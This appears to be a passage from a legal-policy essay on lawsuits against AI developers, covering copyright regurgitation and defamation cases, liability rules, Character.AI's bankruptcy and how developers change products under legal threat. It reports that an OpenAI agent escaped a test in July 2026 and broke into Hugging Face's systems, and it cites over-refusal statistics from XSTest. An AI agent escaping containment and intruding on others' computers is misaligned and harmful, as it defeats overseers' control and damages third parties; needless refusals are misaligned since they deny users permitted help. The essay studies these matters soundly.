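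In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued over song lyrics that Claude had reproduced. The publishers had asked for some of the lyrics by title. They also asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, and Claude responded with lyrics from Don McLean's "American Pie", which the prompt had not mentioned. This second kind of evidence is more persuasive because an ordinary user might receive the lyrics without wanting a copy.

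The publishers argued that Anthropic was also liable for its users' infringement. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed that claim because the publishers had not adequately alleged that any user other than their own testers had infringed. They revised their complaint, and in October 2025 she allowed the claim to proceed.

Exhibit J had helped the Times overcome the same obstacle. In April 2025 Judge Stein let the news publishers proceed with their claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) reports that he relied on hundreds of pages of examples from the Times, dozens of examples from the Daily News, and allegations that users' infringement was "widely publicized".

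The Supreme Court then changed the law in *Cox v. Sony* (2026), a dispute over an internet provider whose customers shared music. The Court held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A plaintiff must show that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. As Microsoft (2026) emphasises in a brief, a provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and did too little to stop it.

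In August the news publishers dropped their claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, and Stein dismissed it permanently, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). After *Cox*, plaintiffs also have much less reason to send a developer documented examples of copying, because the developer's knowledge now adds little to a copyright claim, unlike a defamation claim.

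A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI was responsible for its chatbot's outputs. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had used simple prompts to get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI argued that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. The court disagreed because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and the prompts had done little to shape the answers. It might have ruled differently if GEMA had used elaborate prompts.

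The Munich judges also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. On this view, the copy exists whether or not anyone prompts for it, so a single output that reproduces the lyrics can be enough to prove it, and how often ordinary use produces such outputs hardly matters. The ruling was open to appeal when the court issued it.

In defamation, a tester's knowledge usually weakens the evidence. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host's suit, the journalist Fred Riehl was using ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, not to test the chatbot. It gave an accurate summary when he pasted in passages from the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, it first replied that it could not open the link, then made up the embezzlement complaint against Walters. Riehl soon established that this was false and did not publish it.

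The judge relied on Riehl's disbelief and on Walters's failure to show that OpenAI had been careless or that he had suffered any loss. A case based on a law firm's own searches for falsehoods about its client would be even weaker, because the firm knows the truth before it types the prompt and the client may have consented to the search.

In a claim over defective design, outputs like the paralegal's nine wrong answers about warfarin are only evidence of a violation. How often the system gives such answers in ordinary use matters because a jury may have to compare the risk with the cost of a safer design.

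### Judging a model by realistic use

Much of the argument over the Times's evidence now concerns fair use. A court is more likely to find copying fair if it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose and did not just replace the original. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), which Sag asked the New York court to accept in October 2026, argues that judges should assess whether copying was transformative by looking at a model's outputs "under realistic conditions". Sag writes that he supports neither party, but he considers training a language model highly transformative, which favours OpenAI.

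His test suits the question of whether ChatGPT replaces newspapers. A reader who could get an article only by sending thousands of prompts would find it easier to subscribe. If almost nobody obtains articles this way, the outputs in Exhibit J cost the Times very few sales.

But some real users want to avoid paying for articles. PPC Land reports that the publishers' brief lists tools that people built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall". The names don't establish that the tools worked or that many people used them. A fair measurement would count users who want to avoid paying in proportion to their numbers, even though their prompts are unusual.

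The authors also tried to prove market harm with a paper by their expert Tuhin Chakrabarty, "Generative AI Floods and Dilutes the Market for Books", which concerned competition from AI-written books rather than regurgitation. OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to exclude it, arguing that the authors' lawyers had funded the paper and not disclosed this.

On 6 October 2026, Stein barred the authors from citing the paper and struck a supplemental report by another of their experts. PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026) reports that the authors had already agreed not to rely on the paper, so nobody opposed the motion. OpenAI's web page presents the order as a victory over a study that it says opposing counsel secretly funded. The authors and the paper's writers had denied this funding in sworn statements, and Stein's one-paragraph order does not address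 it.

Both sides in a lawsuit routinely pay experts, and OpenAI retained the experts who produced its own figures. Payment is a greater problem when a paper looks like independent research, because readers will be less alert to choices that favour one side.

### Fabricated, provoked and exaggerated evidence

OpenAI's word "manufacture" covers three different accusations. The first is that a tester could fabricate an output, for example by editing a screenshot, or by telling the chatbot to repeat a sentence and then cropping out the instruction. This would be the closest equivalent of Prenda Law's invented computer break-ins. The full conversation can reveal the fabrication, and so can the company's logs if they survive.

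A tester could instead provoke a real output that few ordinary users would see. Exhibit J appears to be one, based on what is known so far. Whether provocation undermines the evidence depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. Such an output can show that OpenAI trained on an article, however strange the prompt was, as long as the prompt did not contain the text that came back. It is much weaker evidence that readers use ChatGPT in place of a subscription, because few of them would see it.

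The third accusation is that plaintiffs exaggerate how common an output is, for example by presenting the best 100 results of 50,000 attempts as typical. A developer can also mislead by understating it. In January 2024 OpenAI publicly called regurgitation "a rare bug". That is true across all conversations, but it could be badly wrong for people who ask for a famous article, and OpenAI has far better data than its critics to check.

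For some faults, the outputs that matter most are those a user has to provoke. Few newspaper readers will send 10,000 prompts to avoid a subscription fee, but someone who wants to sabotage a water supply might, and one success could be enough. Testing only under ordinary conditions would miss a safeguard that fails on the ten-thousandth attempt.

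## Harms that private lawsuits tend to miss

In the earlier example, the chatbot's advice on sabotaging a water supply led to no lawsuit because it had not injured anyone. Other serious harms do not lead to lawsuits for different reasons.

### Five conditions for a lawsuit

For the searcher, a suit is worth bringing when the expected payment exceeds the cost of searching and suing. This requires five conditions. Somebody must notice the harm, or a search will almost never succeed. The harm must have an identifiable victim with standing to sue. The victim must be able to trace the injury to the AI system. The damages must be large enough to pay for a lawyer. The defendant must also have the money. A plaintiff can't collect more than the defendant's assets, *A*, so the calculation should use the smaller of *A* and the payment *V*.

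| Harm | Does anyone notice? | Identifiable victim? | Traceable to the AI system? | Large enough damages? | Can the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's death | Yes, if relatives find the conversations | Yes | Open to dispute | Yes | Depends on the company |
| Copied text | Yes, by prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes, with statutory damages | Usually |
| Defamation | If the victim hears of it | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Usually |
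| Small biases affecting millions | Only in statistics | Hard to say who | Rarely for one person | Only if victims join together | Usually |
| A near miss | Only if the company reports it | No | Yes, if logs survive | No | Yes, but it owes nothing |
| A mass catastrophe | Yes | Yes, very many | Perhaps | Yes | No |

Lawsuits over copied text meet every condition, and they have produced the largest payment so far. The families' suits are harder because OpenAI can dispute that its chatbot caused a death. The victim of a false accusation is easy to identify but often can't show a loss, which was one of the problems with Walters's suit.

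One missing condition is usually enough to prevent a private suit, so a reform that supplies one condition helps only where the others are already met. For instance, statutory damages would make a biased decision worth suing over, but people would still have to discover that the system had treated them unfairly.

### Small harms to many people

Suppose an AI system that screens job applications offers interviews to 10% of younger applicants but only 9.5% of equally qualified older ones. If two million older people apply, the bias costs them 10,000 interviews, and no applicant can tell whether they lost one. A tester who sent matched applications would need about 55,000 for each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

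Discrimination law can help when the pattern is easy to see. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes recruiting software, after more than 100 employers that used it rejected him. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the case. Mobley's long run of rejections gave him reason to be suspicious, but a bias of half a percentage point would not have caused so many.

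Plaintiffs also usually have to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their injury. Suppose doctors miss 1,000 cancers a year, and a new AI tool for reading scans raises the number to 1,200. Unless the records reveal which cancers the tool caused doctors to miss, each patient can show only a one-in-six chance that it was responsible. All 1,200 lose, and the company pays nothing for the 200 extra missed cancers. If the tool raised the number to 2,100 instead, each patient could show a 52% chance. All 2,100 might then win, although doctors would have missed 1,000 of the cancers without the tool.

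Individual plaintiffs may find it easier to prove that a chatbot harmed them than that many older products did, because a saved conversation can show what they read before acting. People whom an automated system quietly rejected have no such conversation to use as evidence.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

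Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would cut that chance to 0.2%, reducing the expected harm by $800 million a year, so for society it is well worth the cost. But the company can lose no more than $1 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $8 million a year, and the company doesn't adopt it.

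Under strict liability, the company would need more than $6.25 billion in assets before the safeguard paid for itself. Under negligence, the threshold is $5 billion, because a company that installs the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if the accident happens. The safeguard then removes all of the company's expected liability instead of four-fifths. Shavell found more generally that a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care, but less so under negligence than under strict liability.

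That is a modest argument for negligence, the rule that *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) defends as the main basis for suits over the most general AI models. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, takes mass harm and insolvency into account when choosing between the two rules. But he concludes that no change to the liability rules would make lawsuits sufficient on their own, and that government bodies or neutral outside experts must check developers' precautions in advance. The company in the example, for instance, would refuse the safeguard under either rule because it has only $1 billion.

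A company with only $1 billion in assets has little reason to buy a $100 billion insurance policy, because the policy would mostly protect other people. Shavell found that compulsory insurance can restore the company's incentive to be careful if insurers can observe how careful it is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, insurance may make the company less careful by protecting assets it would otherwise have lost.

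Larger companies can pay for larger accidents, but only up to a limit. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no working court to order payment.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A company can run out of money long before it causes a catastrophe. Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle with several families. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) puts the company's assets at $50–100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million.

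Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs alone were probably enough to bankrupt it. Bot Mutiny cites figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month. In August 2026 it was losing $8–9 million a month. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

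The lawsuits may have reduced Character.AI's revenue as well as adding legal bills. After the families sued, the company stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, and it presumably lost some of its most devoted users as a result.

Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a permanent licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims that the company owned. Smirks and Pangs, a company that an investment fund had set up weeks earlier, won the app at auction on 1 December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values that bid at more than $32 million. Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total a little over $52 million, for a company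 that investors had valued at $1 billion in 2023. Neither sale is final until approved by the bankruptcy court, which scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

The families' position depends on whether they have already received their money. Those who received it well before the filing can probably keep it, though a bankruptcy court can sometimes take back payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the filing. Families still waiting for payment and people with new injury claims would ordinarily rank as unsecured creditors, behind lenders with a claim on particular assets and behind the costs of the bankruptcy.

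As an invented example, suppose Character.AI has $30 million left for unsecured creditors, who are owed $60 million in business debts and $240 million in injury claims. Each creditor receives 10 cents on the dollar, so a family with a valid $10 million claim gets $1 million. Families probably can't collect the rest from whoever buys the company's assets. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that the company wants to sell those assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not say how the company will treat the lawsuits.

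Google is a much better source of money than Character.AI. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She filed weeks after the founders and dozens of employees had left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal. Google was also a party to the January settlement, which may have protected the families from much of the loss.

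Future plaintiffs may find it harder to hold Google liable. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, points out that Google did not buy Character.AI itself. A company that absorbs another in a merger takes on its liabilities. Google's deal left Character.AI responsible for its own liabilities, so a plaintiff has to prove that Google itself was at fault.

Bankruptcy can also undo safety improvements. On 14 October, 40 attorneys general warned the court that Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that states later objected to the sale of users' private conversations, including those from more than 2.1 million minors'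 accounts. Few of those minors would have had a claim large enough to interest a lawyer. Character.AI now says it will not transfer any accounts of users under 18.

### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make companies pay for harms that would bankrupt them, most recently in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, which the Oregon Law Review plans to publish in 2027. Since nobody can collect full damages after a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to charge for the risk earlier, when similar conduct causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. They normally award these only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would drop that requirement in such cases.

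Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million. Its systems also cause 20 smaller accidents a year, each doing $500,000 of harm. If courts add $50 million in punitive damages to each accident, the company pays $1 billion a year for the catastrophic risk. A safeguard that halved both the chance of catastrophe and the number of accidents would save the company just over $500 million a year.

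Weil's proposal works only if the precautions that prevent small accidents also make a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore impose the largest punitive damages where that connection is strongest. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers while pursuing a task is a better candidate for large damages than a chatbot that gets a drug dose wrong. If the worst disasters come without smaller accidents of the same kind, courts will have no earlier case in which to award damages for the risk.

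Nobody can calculate the charge precisely, either. In the example, the right addition falls from $50 million to $500,000 per accident if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million instead of one in 10,000. A jury would have to choose between experts who disagree by a factor of 100 or more. Supporters can reply that charging almost nothing for the risk, as courts do now, is also a guess and probably a worse one.

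Constitutional limits on punitive damages are a more immediate problem, and a state legislature could not remove them as it could the requirement of malice. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times the compensation, the company in the example would pay punitive damages of $4.5 million per accident, or $90 million a year, which is 9% of the expected harm from the catastrophe. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Courts may consider harm that the defendant's conduct could have caused the plaintiff, but nearly all of a catastrophe's potential victims would be outside the case.

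Adding $50 million in punitive damages would also bankrupt many start-ups at the first accident, and the threat of further damages would then no longer deter them. A plaintiff with a $500,000 injury could collect more than $50 million, which would encourage the over-enforcement that Landes and Posner described. The government could keep most of the punitive award, much as Polinsky suggested separating the bounty from the fine. That would give lawyers less reason to sue without reducing what the company pays.

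Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of any liability discourages developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, although society depends heavily on them to do both. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because a developer's own estimate of a catastrophic risk would be the plaintiff's best argument for a large award.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is an early test of these ideas, and it met most of the conditions for a suit. OpenAI and Hugging Face announced it themselves, the victim was a known company, nobody disputed which agent was responsible, and OpenAI could easily pay. But there seems to have been no large loss.

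Hugging Face does not appear to have sued. In the comments on a forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one person argued that the company had not suffered enough harm for a civil suit. Another thought it could claim the cost of checking its systems for lasting damage, but that technically sophisticated companies prefer to cooperate so that others keep sharing security information with them. Neither explanation came from Hugging Face. If the second explanation is right, even a somewhat larger loss might not have led to a suit.

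The law would have made a suit difficult anyway. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims of a break-in sue over losses of $5,000 or more, including the cost of investigating it. But the Act requires that someone accessed the computer intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI could argue that it believed it had isolated the agent. A negligence claim does not require intent, but courts usually refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

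Ramakrishnan would change the negligence rules in two ways that fit this case. Developers would owe compensation for some financial losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A plaintiff could also take such a case to a jury without further proof of what the developer had done wrong. Hugging Face would then have a plausible claim, but the changes would not increase the amount it could claim.

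Weil's proposal would give a financial reason to sue. If the clean-up cost $400,000 and a court could add punitive damages of 100 times that amount, the claim would be worth about $40 million, which might outweigh the wish to cooperate. But with that much at stake, OpenAI might also have been slower to tell anyone about the break-in.

Public enforcers depended less on how much Hugging Face lost. Iowa sued over OpenAI's testing even though the agent had broken into a company's systems rather than the state's. If a similar escape had reached nobody else's computers, Hugging Face would have had no claim, and perhaps no one outside OpenAI would have known about it.

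### Faults that stay hidden after someone finds them

Even when somebody sues, other companies and users may learn about the fault late or never. Garcia's case settled after 15 months without a trial. The coordinated suits over GPT-4o are still pending, although the model was available in ChatGPT for only 21 months. A verdict on GPT-4o will come too late for nearly all of its users, whereas a verdict three years after a fatal crash can still protect most owners of a car that stays on the road for 15 years.

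Slow litigation delays the release of internal records more than the release of what a chatbot wrote. A complaint is normally public once filed, and the Raines' complaint quoted their son's conversations at length. Competitors could read those passages and test their own systems straight away, but they had no access to OpenAI's safety tests, because such records usually come out much later, through discovery or at trial.

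A confidential settlement can keep such records private permanently, as in the warfarin example, and the people who might suffer the same harm have no say in it.

General Motors' faulty ignition switches show how much harm confidential settlements can do. The switches could turn off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. GM settled several claims over crashes confidentially. Then an engineer working for the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a crash in 2010, discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. GM settled with the parents in 2013 and began recalling the cars in February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The parents' lawsuit exposed a defect that the federal safety regulator had missed, but the earlier settlements had helped to keep other drivers from learning of the danger.

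Since 1990, Florida, where Garcia sued, has refused to enforce agreements that conceal a public hazard. But someone still has to suspect that an agreement conceals a hazard and challenge it in court.

Many companies' terms of use require customers to take complaints to an arbitrator instead of to court, and OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included such a clause. The hearings are private, and the clauses usually forbid class actions, a restriction the Supreme Court allowed in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). A user who loses $50 because of a chatbot's mistake has no practical way to join with 100,000 others who have the same complaint.

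In September 2025, a mother testifying as Jane Doe told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said those terms limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI denied claiming that such a limit applied to her case.

Arbitration clauses don't bind anyone who never accepted the terms, such as Hugging Face, most copyright owners or the victims of a user's violence. Minors can often cancel their contracts, and in some states relatives who sue over a death are not bound by what the dead person signed. The clauses are therefore most effective at hiding small losses to adult customers.

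Lawyers can make even those losses expensive for a company by filing thousands of individual arbitration claims at once, because the company usually pays most of the fees for each one. In 2020 Judge Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, as its own contract required. The couriers' law firm, now called Keller Postman, represents Florida against OpenAI. Mass filings give a company a reason to settle, but the hearings and usually the settlement terms stay private, so other customers may never learn what went wrong.

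## How developers change their products and records under threat of suit

A developer that expects more lawsuits can change what its chatbot does, who may use it, or what its files contain. Any of these changes may reduce the number of suits, so a fall in suits would not show that users had become safer.

### Four responses and how to tell them apart

Suppose the company in the warfarin example has settled with the injured patient and wants to avoid a second case. It has four main options.

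| Response | Example | Harmful answers | Harmless requests | Internal records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system safer | Correct the answer and check similar drugs | Fall, even for drugs nobody sued over | Little change | Little change |
| Refuse or block more | Decline every question about medicines | Fall | More refusals | Little change |
| Withdraw from a market | Close the service to some users | Stop for those users | Those users get no answers | Little change |
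| Leave less evidence | Stop testing drug answers and delete chats sooner | Little change | Little change | Shrink |

An outsider can tell the first three apart by sending the same prompts before and after a suit, along with related prompts that no plaintiff has mentioned. If the chatbot now warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin but still approves naproxen with another blood thinner, the company has addressed one lawsuit and left most of the fault in place. Outsiders usually can't see a change in the records until a court orders disclosure.

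It is hard to prove that a lawsuit caused a developer to make a change, because a teenager's death can lead to a lawsuit, news reports, a Senate hearing and a new law within weeks, and the developer may be responding to any of them.

### Limits on teenagers

Character.AI announced changes on 22 October 2024, the day news of Megan Garcia's suit broke. The changes included a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line if they mentioned harming themselves. Families in Texas sued in December, and within days the company announced a separate model for teenagers. The company probably didn't build that model in a few days, so the suits may have affected the timing of the announcements more than their content.

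Character.AI made its biggest change a year later. On 29 October 2025 it said that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from the company in September. California's governor had signed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, in mid-October, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. But the families' suits may have affected the company indirectly by drawing lawmakers' attention to it, since Garcia had testified to the Senate in September.

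The developer withdrew from a market. That protects teenagers only if the app can identify them and they don't move to one with weaker safeguards.

OpenAI promised parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. In a post that day, the company said it had planned to describe its safety work after its next major update, but was doing so early because of recent cases of people using ChatGPT in a crisis. This explanation is better evidence than the dates alone that something hurried the company, though the cause could have been the deaths or the publicity rather than the suit.

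OpenAI released the controls on 29 September. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and receive an alert if it detects signs of acute distress. By then the Federal Trade Commission had also questioned OpenAI, and Adam Raine's father had testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia.

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, after Florida had sued and 42 attorneys general had begun investigating. Those actions may have sped up the release, but OpenAI had already announced plans for a separate teenage version in September 2025. Meta, which was not a defendant in the families' suits, announced parental controls for its own AI characters in October 2025. This suggests that public pressure would have produced some of these changes even without the suits.

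Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT itself became safer. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version, so failures fell by about three-fifths. But OpenAI designed the tests and decided what counted as a good answer. A year later, Common Sense Media found that some protections in the teenage version did not work as intended.

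### Filters, blocked names and refusals

OpenAI began work on its filter to prevent the reproduction of protected text before anyone sued it over ChatGPT. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs date the start to May 2022, six months before the chatbot's launch. They say staff on an internal effort called Project Giraffe ran evaluations in May and June 2023, shortly after The New York Times wrote to OpenAI to object to its use of articles.

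The threat of a suit therefore probably influenced the filter, but it can't be the only reason the filter exists. Verbatim copying is also a fault in a product meant to write new text, and it can reveal personal information. By 2021, researchers had extracted people's names and phone numbers from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) cites the low rate of regurgitation to argue that training on articles is fair use. The filter also strengthens this defence by lowering that rate, though it doesn't change what OpenAI copied for training. It still benefits publishers, because fewer readers get their articles free.

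Publishers that never sued may get less protection from OpenAI's filter against regurgitated text. According to the motion, OpenAI built tools to find the plaintiffs' articles in its training data, then narrowed the results for the Times to those the models were likely to regurgitate. If the filter relies mainly on such lists, it would protect the companies most likely to sue and leave others exposed. Researchers could test this by comparing how often ChatGPT reproduces equally famous articles from publishers that sued and publishers that did not.

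Some blocks have a clearer connection to legal threats. In Ars Technica's *Certain Names Make ChatGPT Grind to a Halt, and We Know Why*, Edwards (2024) reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain people's names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. Hood had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Such a block prevents the libel, but it also prevents true statements about Hood and anyone who shares his name. Henderson and colleagues had predicted that defamation law might lead to a chatbot that says nothing about people.

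Blocking a person's name can also fail to stop a chatbot from spreading false claims about them. The activist Robby Starbuck complained to Meta in 2024 that its chatbot falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol. According to his later lawsuit, Meta blocked his name, but users could still reach false claims about him in other ways. A Meta executive publicly apologised and admitted that the fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

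In late 2025, Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a false sexual assault allegation against her. Developers could still use Gemma in their own software, where it could repeat the error without Google seeing it.

Broader measurements of over-refusal do not show much influence from lawsuits. For *XSTest* (2024), Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright, but only 14% when the researchers removed its standard instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4 refused well under a tenth. Both companies faced the same American law, so their own choices evidently mattered a great deal.

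Those models are now obsolete, and developers have since tried to reduce refusals. In August 2025, the month of the Raine suit, OpenAI described how it had trained GPT-5 to answer as fully as it safely could where earlier models would have refused. If legal risk were the main influence on refusals, developers would probably have made their models refuse more as suits increased. Lawsuits could still have raised refusals on particular subjects, such as suicide. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often models refused on the subject of each new suit, before and after it was filed, with how often they refused on similar subjects that no plaintiff had raised.

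### Evidence from medicine and patents

Economists have better evidence from other fields, where some people or companies faced a greater risk of suits than others in a similar position.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied the American military's health system. Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in military hospitals, though their relatives could. Service members could sue over care they received in civilian hospitals. When the military closed hospitals on some bases, patients moved to civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Using these differences, Frakes and Gruber found suggestive evidence that immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

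Doctors who could be sued were therefore probably providing some care that protected them more than their patients. The AI equivalent might be a warning or helpline message that a developer adds to every conversation about sadness, whether or not it helps. But the comparison may make lawsuits look less useful than they are for AI. AI developers have fewer other checks than doctors, who have licences to lose and long-established standards to follow even when nobody can sue them. Developers may also lose users by annoying them with needless warnings, whereas doctors seldom pay for the extra tests they order.

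*Patent Trolls* (2019), by Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, offers a closer comparison with copyright trolls. It examines suits by companies that own patents but make no products. These companies tended to sue cash-rich firms, even when the cash came from a business unrelated to the patent. Firms that settled or lost then cut their research spending substantially relative to firms whose cases were dismissed. Comparing these two groups is informative only if they would otherwise have spent similarly, and firms with weak defences may have differed in other ways.

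These results suggest how an AI company might respond to a large payment over a technicality, such as a missing notice. They are a poor guide to suits over dangerous advice, because those suits can reveal a fault the developer can fix, while a patent suit costs a firm money without revealing anything wrong with its product.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) examines a wave of suits over jaw implants. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices. Patenting of the materials themselves did not fall significantly, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

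The closest equivalent is a large developer that sells access to its model to small companies making therapy apps or talking toys. If one of these companies went bankrupt, families with claims over its app might sue the developer instead. If the developer earns little from these customers, it may forbid such products, and useful apps would disappear along with harmful ones. The study applies less to ChatGPT, because OpenAI can't abandon its main product so easily.

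Liability can also encourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found fewer new medical device patents after states limited the damages that patients could win from health care providers. One explanation is that doctors who have less to fear from a lawsuit will pay less for a safer device. Companies that use chatbots to serve customers might likewise pay more for a reliable model if they are liable for its mistakes.

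### Why a company may prefer not to know

A developer that tests its chatbot may find and correct a fault, but it also creates a record that a plaintiff can use. Ramakrishnan argues that such a record can help prove that the product causes a certain harm and that the company knew of the danger. Proof of knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages.

Suppose a chatbot has an even chance of containing a fault that would do $40 million of harm. Many victims would never sue, so the company would pay only $10 million in compensation. A $1 million test would reveal the fault, and a repair would cost $15 million. If the company knew of the fault and did nothing, juries would add $20 million in punitive damages, so it would pay for the repair. Testing therefore has an expected cost of $8.5 million, the price of the test plus half the price of the repair. If the company doesn't test, it expects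 to pay $5 million, half of the $10 million in compensation. It therefore has a financial reason not to test, although the expected harm to the public is $20 million.

The result changes if juries punish companies as severely for failing to test as for failing to act on test results. A company that never tests would then expect to pay half of $30 million, or $15 million, and testing would be cheaper. The incentive to test therefore depends heavily on whether courts excuse ignorance or treat it as carelessness.

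Fear of bad publicity also discourages testing, even when nobody can sue. In many other industries, such as chemicals and cars, regulators can counteract both pressures by requiring companies to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because developers face no comparable requirements and much of the expertise needed to understand the risks is inside the companies. California and New York now require the most advanced developers to adopt safety protocols, but these laws focus on catastrophic dangers.

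Companies can also leave less evidence by publishing a model's weights. If customers use a model through the developer's own service, the developer's logs may show who used it to plan a cyberattack. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model privately, and victims will struggle to prove which model the attacker used. As Ramakrishnan points out, the need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier form of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury can fault the developer for publishing the weights without a good reason.

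Developers can also have lawyers direct the tests. American law generally protects confidential legal advice and work done to prepare for a lawsuit, so the other side may never see the results. The News Plaintiffs cite an item on OpenAI's list of withheld documents, described as "prepared at the direction of" its outside lawyers and apparently connected with Project Giraffe. The developer can still use such a test to fix its product, but outsiders won't be able to learn from it.

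Legal privilege is an uncertain protection for company lawyers' messages, as a dispute over OpenAI's deletion of pirated books shows. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company's in-house lawyers to share their messages about the deletion with the authors suing it, Law360 reported. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026), he said at a January hearing that the messages might be privileged, but that OpenAI's change of position was "not a good look".

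Proof that OpenAI knowingly infringed copyright would multiply the maximum statutory damages by five, for example from $3 billion to $15 billion for 100,000 works.

Still, some companies publish damaging facts while being sued. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Any family suing OpenAI can cite the figure to show that the company knew about the danger. OpenAI published it with test results for its updated model, perhaps because it judged that showing progress was worth the legal risk.

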